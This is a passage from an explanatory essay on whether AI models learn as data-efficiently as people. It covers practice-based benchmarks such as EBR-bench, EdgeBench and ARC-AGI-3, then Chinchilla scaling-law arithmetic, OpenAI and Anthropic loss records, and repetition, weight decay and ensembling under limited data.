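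Patel links this spending to how reinforcement learning works. The model must already succeed sometimes for the training to work, so the laboratories need human demonstrations in every field where they want it to be competent. The model then attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel compares this to needing decades of courses, with hundreds of professors teaching at once, to learn how to tidy up a Word file.

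Patel's best answer to the view that people only look efficient because evolution pretrained them is that it can't explain why models need so much more data to learn each additional skill. On that view, pretraining lets a model catch up with evolution, but the model still needs a great deal of data to learn something new, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that self-driving cars use a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's first 16 years as training.

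Another reply, which Patel largely accepts, is that the inefficiency may not matter commercially. A person has to learn each skill separately, but a laboratory trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so common office tasks are worth training for. The reply works less well for jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, and Patel counts software engineering among them.

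However, the spending doesn't show how much data a skill requires. Laboratories buy data as long as it improves the product enough to pay for itself, so their spending could be well above the minimum for a competent model. They also want one model to serve every law firm and handle every kind of filing, whereas a junior lawyer only has to learn how one office works. Patel adds that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel takes this as a sign that data drives progress, since anyone can copy data by querying a public model. The short gap is some evidence for that view, but published research and staff moving between companies would also help the followers catch up.

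LIMO and s1 are compatible with Patel's account, because they used a model that had already had this kind of preparation. A better test of the argument would give a model a task that nobody had prepared it for and enough time to practise. Several benchmarks from 2026 come close to this.

### Replaying an obscure board game

Epoch AI built a test called EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Few people write about the game, so a model is unlikely to have learned good strategy in pretraining. The game also involves little spatial reasoning, so a model's poor visual ability does not hold it back much. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

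In the first version, a model played the game 10 or 30 times in a row, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could keep notes. Its parameters didn't change, so it could retain what it learned only in its notes or in the summaries it wrote when its context grew too long.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The models probably started better than most beginners, who the researchers guessed would complete zero to eight objectives. They stayed far below an expert human, who scored 20.

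The models repeatedly made the basic tactical mistake of chasing objectives without first dealing with the creatures attacking them, so they took more damage than the expert. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage and could play around 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round and lasted about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds.

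They also experimented surprisingly little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 broad types, but the models used their favourite type in between 50% and 100% of practice games. Giving them an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were only part of the problem. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.)

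Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the benchmark's current design, in which a model gets eight practice playthroughs and two that count, and its score is the better of those two. To measure learning, the researchers also test the model without practice, telling it that it has only two playthroughs and that both count. The learning score is the difference between the model's scores with and without practice, which distinguishes a model that improves with practice from one that was good at the start.

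For a human baseline, the researchers recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks, with varying experience of the game. Two dropped out. The others played under similar conditions, using a text interface with the same information. They played for up to 60 hours and earned $30 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

A person can play a game for the first time only once, so the learning score for people is the best score from their last two playthroughs minus the best from their first two. The players knew that their first games wouldn't count, which could have made their improvement look larger than it was. The researchers read the game records and found nobody who wasn't trying in the early games, so the bias is probably modest.

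Scores rose abruptly in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers. The card let a player bypass much of the tiring travel that makes the game difficult. The top human participant had used it too, so it was a legitimate discovery, but whether a model can find one trick is a poor test of learning. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and explained the change in an update on 7 October. Earlier models had never worked out how to exploit the card fully, and several scored about the same without it.

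The learning scores, which in July had been negative or indistinguishable from zero, also began to rise. By October, Epoch AI had found that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, by almost as much as people do.

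This is a large change in a few months. In July, Epoch AI took the flat scores as evidence that AI systems were still fairly limited by the range of their training data. The newer models may have trained on more games or on more long tasks that reward good note-taking, and nobody outside the companies can easily check. Either way, they can now improve at an unfamiliar game from a few dozen hours' worth of human play, which is the kind of learning Patel's essay found missing.

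The benchmark may still understate what models can do. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, praised the game but criticised how the test handled memory. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditor suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure. Scores also depend on when a program condenses the model's working text. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower when this happened at 250,000 tokens than when it could use nearly its full capacity.

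### Twelve hours on one task

A single board game may not be representative of other tasks. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) covers 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, which took human experts an average of 57 hours each. A model works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests any number of times and submit work to a separate judging program, which scores it against hidden cases and returns feedback. The study took about 38,000 hours of running time.

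The researchers recorded the best score each model had reached so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it over all the tasks:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

The averages follow a simple curve very closely:

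S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The proposed explanation is that solving one part of a task helps with the parts next to it. Progress would then be slow at first, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when little remains to be solved. Progress on single tasks is much less smooth, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

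A best-so-far score can never fall, so it would rise even if the model were only guessing repeatedly. To control for this, *EdgeBench* compared a continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour attempts, with nothing carried over between attempts. Across 17 tasks, the continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The 6.9-point gain from accumulated experience is fairly small compared with the 36.1 points the model could reach without it.

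The process can be laborious. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the original detector data. It raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which improved the score noticeably. It did this by splitting the error into parts, finding that its estimate of the source's motion was the main weakness, and working on that for an hour.

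Newer models improve more in the same amount of time. On 18 tasks where all the models began with similar scores, averaging about 7 points, the gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The fitted trend in this gain for the leading models doubles about every three months. Similar starting scores don't fully rule out prior knowledge, since a model may already know methods that only raise its score after the first attempt. But a larger share of the newer models' submissions were also improvements, which suggests they were making better use of feedback.

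A model that spends 12 hours improving a program in *EdgeBench* ends up with a better program, but the score doesn't show whether it would do the next such task any faster. In EBR-bench, by contrast, every playthrough starts afresh, so the model can carry over only what it has learned.

### Counting actions against people's

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, tests how much experience a model needs. It consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, then finish a series of levels. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes on each level compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

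ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it used the median number of actions among those who finished. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline somewhat more demanding than the performance of an average person.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels,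 and about half as many on average.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Much of Astra's difficulty was therefore in retaining what it had worked out. Its notes were already very compact, using a kind of algebraic shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and its planned moves.

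Zeng and colleagues had reached a similar score in July without a new model. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, which serves as a simple world model. The model checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far and uses the program to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, up from 13.33% without the harness. The harness did not change the models' parameters, so they evidently already had most of the necessary ability and were using it poorly.

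Astra can therefore learn a new game of this kind from less experience than most people need, if only experience within the game is counted. This is evidence against the idea that models always need far more practice than people to learn something new. The result doesn't show how much data models need before they reach that point, which is the larger part of Patel's complaint. The games are also an easier setting than a job. As ARC Prize notes, their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. A player can find out immediately what an action does, while a lawyer may wait years to learn that a clause was badly drafted.

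## Whether larger models need less data

GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than most people, but only after OpenAI had pretrained it. Claim (b), that pretraining itself could work with much less data, would look more plausible if data needs fell as models grew. Two statements about this sound contradictory, but both are well supported:

- A larger model needs fewer tokens than a smaller one to reach the same loss.
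- A developer with more computation to spend gets the lowest loss by training a larger model on more tokens.

The first is about reaching a fixed loss, while the second is about getting the lowest loss a budget allows, which is what developers usually want.

### Two scaling laws

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. They concluded that developers should use most of any extra computation to make models larger. By their formula, a developer with a hundred times the computation should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. OpenAI followed this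 advice with GPT-3, which it trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found instead that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. A hundred times the computation therefore calls for roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. The optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. They based these findings on more than 400 models that they trained, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

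DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had used about the same computation on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on nearly five times as much text, and it scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how the earlier study had scheduled its training steps. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) later traced it to other details, including how the two studies counted the computation in a model's last layer and how they tuned small models. Under either explanation, the first statement still holds, because the dispute was about how many more tokens to train on when the computing budget grows.

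The Chinchilla law has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model. It shrinks as *N* grows, and α sets how quickly.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as *D* grows.

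*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The published constants matched those points poorly, and the new ones agree better with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
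| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. With the newer constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is unavoidable, 0.081 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data.

### The most that size could save

The formula also gives the largest saving in data that extra parameters could bring. The computation needed for training is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the size term by α% of its value, and the lost tokens raise the data term by β% of its value. At the compute-optimal point these two changes cancel out:

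α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. A model with unlimited parameters has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller corpus *D′*, whose data term is as large as the other model's two terms combined:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This ratio is about 8.5 with the original constants and about 7.1 with the newer ones, so an infinitely large model would need about an eighth or a seventh of the data. For Chinchilla, the newer constants imply that 190 billion tokens would have been enough instead of 1.4 trillion.

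Most of the saving comes from the first few increases in size. These figures use the newer constants and start from a compute-optimal model:

| Parameters | Data needed for the same loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.7 times less | 1.15 times as much |
| 10 times as many | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times as many | 5.3 times less | 19 times as much |
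| 1,000 times as many | 6.3 times less | 160 times as much |
| Unlimited | 7.1 times less | Unlimited |

Doubling a model's size is worthwhile if data are scarce, since it reduces the tokens needed by over 40% for about 15% more computation. Going from 100 times to 1,000 times the parameters saves few additional tokens and requires much more computation.

The possible saving is larger for a model that trained on more than the compute-optimal amount of data, because such a model is small for its corpus. If it trained on ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size, the ratio becomes:

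(1 + (β/α) × 10^β)^(1/β)

Under both sets of constants, unlimited parameters would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about 29. Part of that saving comes only from reversing the developer's decision to use a small model, since a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about a quarter to a third of the tokens. Going from that model to unlimited parameters would provide the remaining factor of seven or eight.

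A 29-fold saving on a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would still leave more than a trillion tokens. The calculation therefore supports a moderate version of claim (b) but does not support claim (c). It also implies that brain size could explain only a limited part of people's advantage, at least if the brain learned the way these models do.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, and nobody can test it on an infinitely large model. Many current models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes it unclear what *N* should be. The law assumes that every token is new, but a developer short of text would probably train on the same text several times, and repeated text follows somewhat different laws. Most importantly, *B* and β describe one way of training. A method that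 learned more from each token would change them, so the limit of seven or eight applies to making current models bigger, not to learning in general.

### Why corpora have grown anyway

Developers have mostly followed the second statement as their budgets have grown. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give about 9 billion tokens for OpenWebText, a public corpus similar to the one used to train GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion in 2022. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and about 15 trillion for Llama 3. DeepSeek used 8.1 trillion for its second version, 14.8 trillion for its third and 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

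Many developers also train models on well over the compute-optimal amount of data. Meta estimated that about 200 billion tokens would have been compute-optimal for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but it trained the model on 75 times as many, and the model kept improving. A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one and costs less to run, which matters because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it.

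Reinforcement learning makes the cost of running a model matter even more, because the model generates so many rollouts. Patel and Han estimate that, for these reasons, frontier models are up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. At that ratio, the formula gives a possible data saving of 140- to 180-fold, though the ratio is far outside the range of the original experiments. This would reduce 33 trillion tokens to around 200 billion, or about 1.5 million books.

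Rising token counts are poor evidence that large models need so much data. Developers have used large amounts of data to save on computation, which made sense while they could still find more text. If new text becomes scarcer than computation, they can train larger models on less of it and accept higher running costs.

### Better data and better models

Developers change their training methods and corpora, as well as model size, from one generation to the next. Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of these changes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public corpus from the same year. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models with different combinations of recipes and corpora at several budgets.

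Patel and Han compared these models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing them by loss on a single text would have been misleading, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. The researchers measured progress by how much less computation a model needed to reach the same score, so a new corpus that cut the computation to a tenth counted as a tenfold gain.

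At the largest budget tested, better data gave a 12.0-fold saving and better models a 3.7-fold saving. The two effects seem largely independent. A simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of a newer corpus didn't depend much on which recipe it was paired with.

These are savings in computation, and the number of tokens would fall by less. If a developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, a 12-fold saving reduces each by a factor of about 3.5. A model trained on a better corpus may need fewer tokens, but building that corpus involves collecting and sorting much more text. OpenWebText contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, whereas newer corpora start from scrapes of the whole web and keep the most useful parts. Some use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

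The experiment was also very small, with a maximum compute budget of 10^19 operations, about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 required. A compute-optimal model on that budget would have roughly 290 million parameters and be trained on about 6 billion tokens. Benchmark scores are noisy at this scale, so Patel and Han repeated training runs with different random starting points.

There are good reasons to expect a different balance between data and model improvements in large models. A large model has more capacity than a small one, so it can absorb more poor text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering can even be harmful at large scale, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. A comparison at one small scale also misses the main benefit of many model inventions, which is to make very large training runs possible. Without them, a run might become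 unstable or run out of memory.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. If it turns out to be a poor substitute for new human text, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to run out, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. They have no particular evidence that this is happening.

### Loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders had little idea how pretraining was progressing at the leading companies until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's own record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent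 research tool but saw several drawbacks in using it to limit development.

The approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the two records.

| Developer | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 0.91 |
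| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
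| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict better. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase, and Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that its measure uses natural logarithms. On that scale, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.761 to 47%.

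The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. Under ordinary scaling, the fall should slow over time. If developers increase parameters and tokens by the same factor every year, the two reducible terms each shrink by a fixed percentage a year, so loss falls by less each year.

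Anthropic's curve bends less. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November model. This comparison is rougher than METR's because it uses only three models and the November model is unreleased.

### Explanations for the faster fall

The break in OpenAI's record may reflect a delay in its scaling. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. The fast fall would then reflect OpenAI catching up, and gw thinks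 METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

The data fit this account fairly well. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. This long flat stretch makes the later fall in loss look more dramatic. Anthropic's loss also started falling faster, but the change was milder, which suggests that some of the acceleration was particular to OpenAI.

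The measurement could also explain part of the curve's shape. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised this possibility; thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a little test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have hidden some progress around 2024. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed something again.

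Kaplan attributes much of the recent improvement at Anthropic to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. Many people had assumed such models needed more.

In a reply there, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov guesses that new methods cut the computation needed for pretraining about threefold in 2026. Nesov also guesses that both companies continue pretraining existing models, and that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training. These are outside estimates, but they show that very different changes could have lowered the loss. A threefold saving in computation would let developers use about 1.7 times fewer tokens if they cut model size and data by the same factor.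 Continued pretraining would use more tokens, and delayed scaling would use more parameters, more tokens or both.

### Why a lower loss doesn't reveal the amount of data

The Chinchilla law shows how many routes lead to the same loss. Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and wants to reduce its loss by 0.04. With the newer constants, any of these would be enough:

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Training computation |
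|---|---|---|---|
| More text only | Same | 8 times as many | 8 times as much |
| A larger model only | 7 times as many | Same | 7 times as much |
| Both together | 2.3 times as many | 2.3 times as many | 5 times as much |
| A much larger model with less text | 58 times as many | Half as many | 29 times as much |
| A method that cuts both reducible terms by a quarter | Same | Same | Same |

Nobody could tell from the two losses alone whether the developer had used eight times as many tokens or half as many. Knowing the computation would help, and Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with computation on the horizontal axis. But the limit of 10^26 operations still allows training on 33 trillion tokens with about 500 billion parameters active for each token, or on 100 trillion tokens with about 170 billion. McCandlish's disclosure therefore doesn't imply that Claude models were trained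 on less text than DeepSeek's.

The choice of corpus also affects loss. A company that raises the share of code in its corpus will probably get a lower loss on a code test, even if the total number of tokens stays the same. Loss can also be a poor measure of ability. As an extreme example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains one. They add that a new tokenizer or a training objective other than next-token prediction could make losses hard to compare.

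Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and o3's was only 0.002 lower. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored 137. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of this difference, so a company can build a more capable model without improving its pretraining. The pretraining loss doesn't reflect the additional tasks and rollouts this requires.

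The reverse also seems to have happened in 2026, when improvement in the losses of OpenAI's models accelerated but capability indices did not accelerate as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer.

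## Getting more from a fixed amount of text

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published don't show how much text each model was trained on. To find out whether computation can replace data, researchers have to keep the corpus fixed and vary everything else. They have mostly done this with small models because the experiments take hundreds of training runs.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text several times. Each complete pass through the corpus is an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that up to about four epochs work almost as well as the same quantity of fresh text. After around 40, further passes added very little. They described this with a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

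effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Setting R* to 15 roughly reproduces the findings. Four passes over the same text are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 40 are worth about 15, and no number is worth more than 16.

Under this formula, repeating text can stop helping but never does harm. In practice, a model that trains on the same text too often starts to overfit. It learns details peculiar to that text, and its loss on new text rises. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 2023 study acknowledged this problem and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting its formula.

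Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher, and the gap widened faster than the number of repeats. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. The simplest of their formulas adds a penalty for this:

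L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

*P* is a fitted constant and the other symbols are as before. Each repeat lowers the third term, because the model learns something from each pass, but also raises the penalty, which doubles if the model has twice as many parameters or half as much unique text. The penalty probably grows with model size because a larger model can memorise more.

The Chinchilla formula doesn't capture this because it has only one number for data, *D*. It predicts the same loss for a billion different tokens as for 100 million tokens repeated ten times. Its only term for model size falls as the model grows, so it always predicts a lower loss for a bigger model trained on the same data.

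One might expect the penalty to favour small models, but it can favour large ones trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues gave three formulas the same 500 million unique tokens and the same computing budget, then trained the model each one recommended:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
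| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Repetition seems to be more useful in some kinds of fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on long worked solutions do better with many passes over a small set than with fewer passes over a larger one, and that they forget less of their general knowledge.

### Making it harder to memorise

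Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data repeatedly push it away from zero, so the model is less likely to store a detail that appears in only one passage. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

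The best setting depends on the size of the run. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for it at 110 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of epochs, and fitted:

weight decay = 108 × N^0.398 × R^0.660 / U^0.870

Here *R* is the total number of epochs, including the first. Weight decay should increase by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles, 32% when the number of parameters doubles, and 83% when the amount of unique text halves.

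Earlier recipes kept weight decay the same at every scale, so extra computation eventually made the predicted loss worse. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, with about 10^19 operations. Baron and colleagues adjusted the weight decay and averaged the predictions of several models (ensembling), which lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same computation and to less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

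### Training as if computation were free

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. Their corpus was about the size of 1,500 books. They built up their method in stages:

1. They began with standard practice, tuning the number of epochs and the size of the model. The loss rose again if either was too large, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.
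2. They tuned weight decay for each size. The largest models needed a setting of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.
3. They trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, with different random starting points and orderings of the data, and averaged their predictions. Three such models already beat the 3.43 limit. With somewhat more epochs and less weight decay for each member, the fitted limit for an unlimited number of models was 3.27.
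4. They combined the two approaches, increasing both the size and the number of models. The estimated limit was 3.17.

Averaging can help even when every model has trained on the same text. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that a text contains several clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely on some and miss others. Models with different starting points miss different ones. A model that has slightly overfitted can therefore still help the group, since the others don't share all its mistakes.

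To turn a lower loss into a saving in data, the researchers also trained models by the standard method on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They drew a curve through these losses and found the point where it reached 3.17, at a little over a billion tokens. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of data:

gain = tokens the standard method needs / tokens the new method used

This gives a gain of 5.17, extrapolated to a group of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best group that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its gain was 3.75. With strong weight decay but no averaging, the gain was 2.09 for the best trained model and 2.29 in the limit.

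Running a group of models takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every prompt. Distillation reduces this computation by training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger model or a group, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for its eight teachers and 3.57 for the best model of its size trained alone. The student had an eighth of the group's parameters but kept 83% of the improvement over the single model.

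They also tried the method on Meta's Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that had already been pretrained. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens, with settings from an earlier paper, averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain, but part of it comes from the earlier paper's settings. Changing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, raised a single copy's average from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens.

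### The NanoGPT Slowrun

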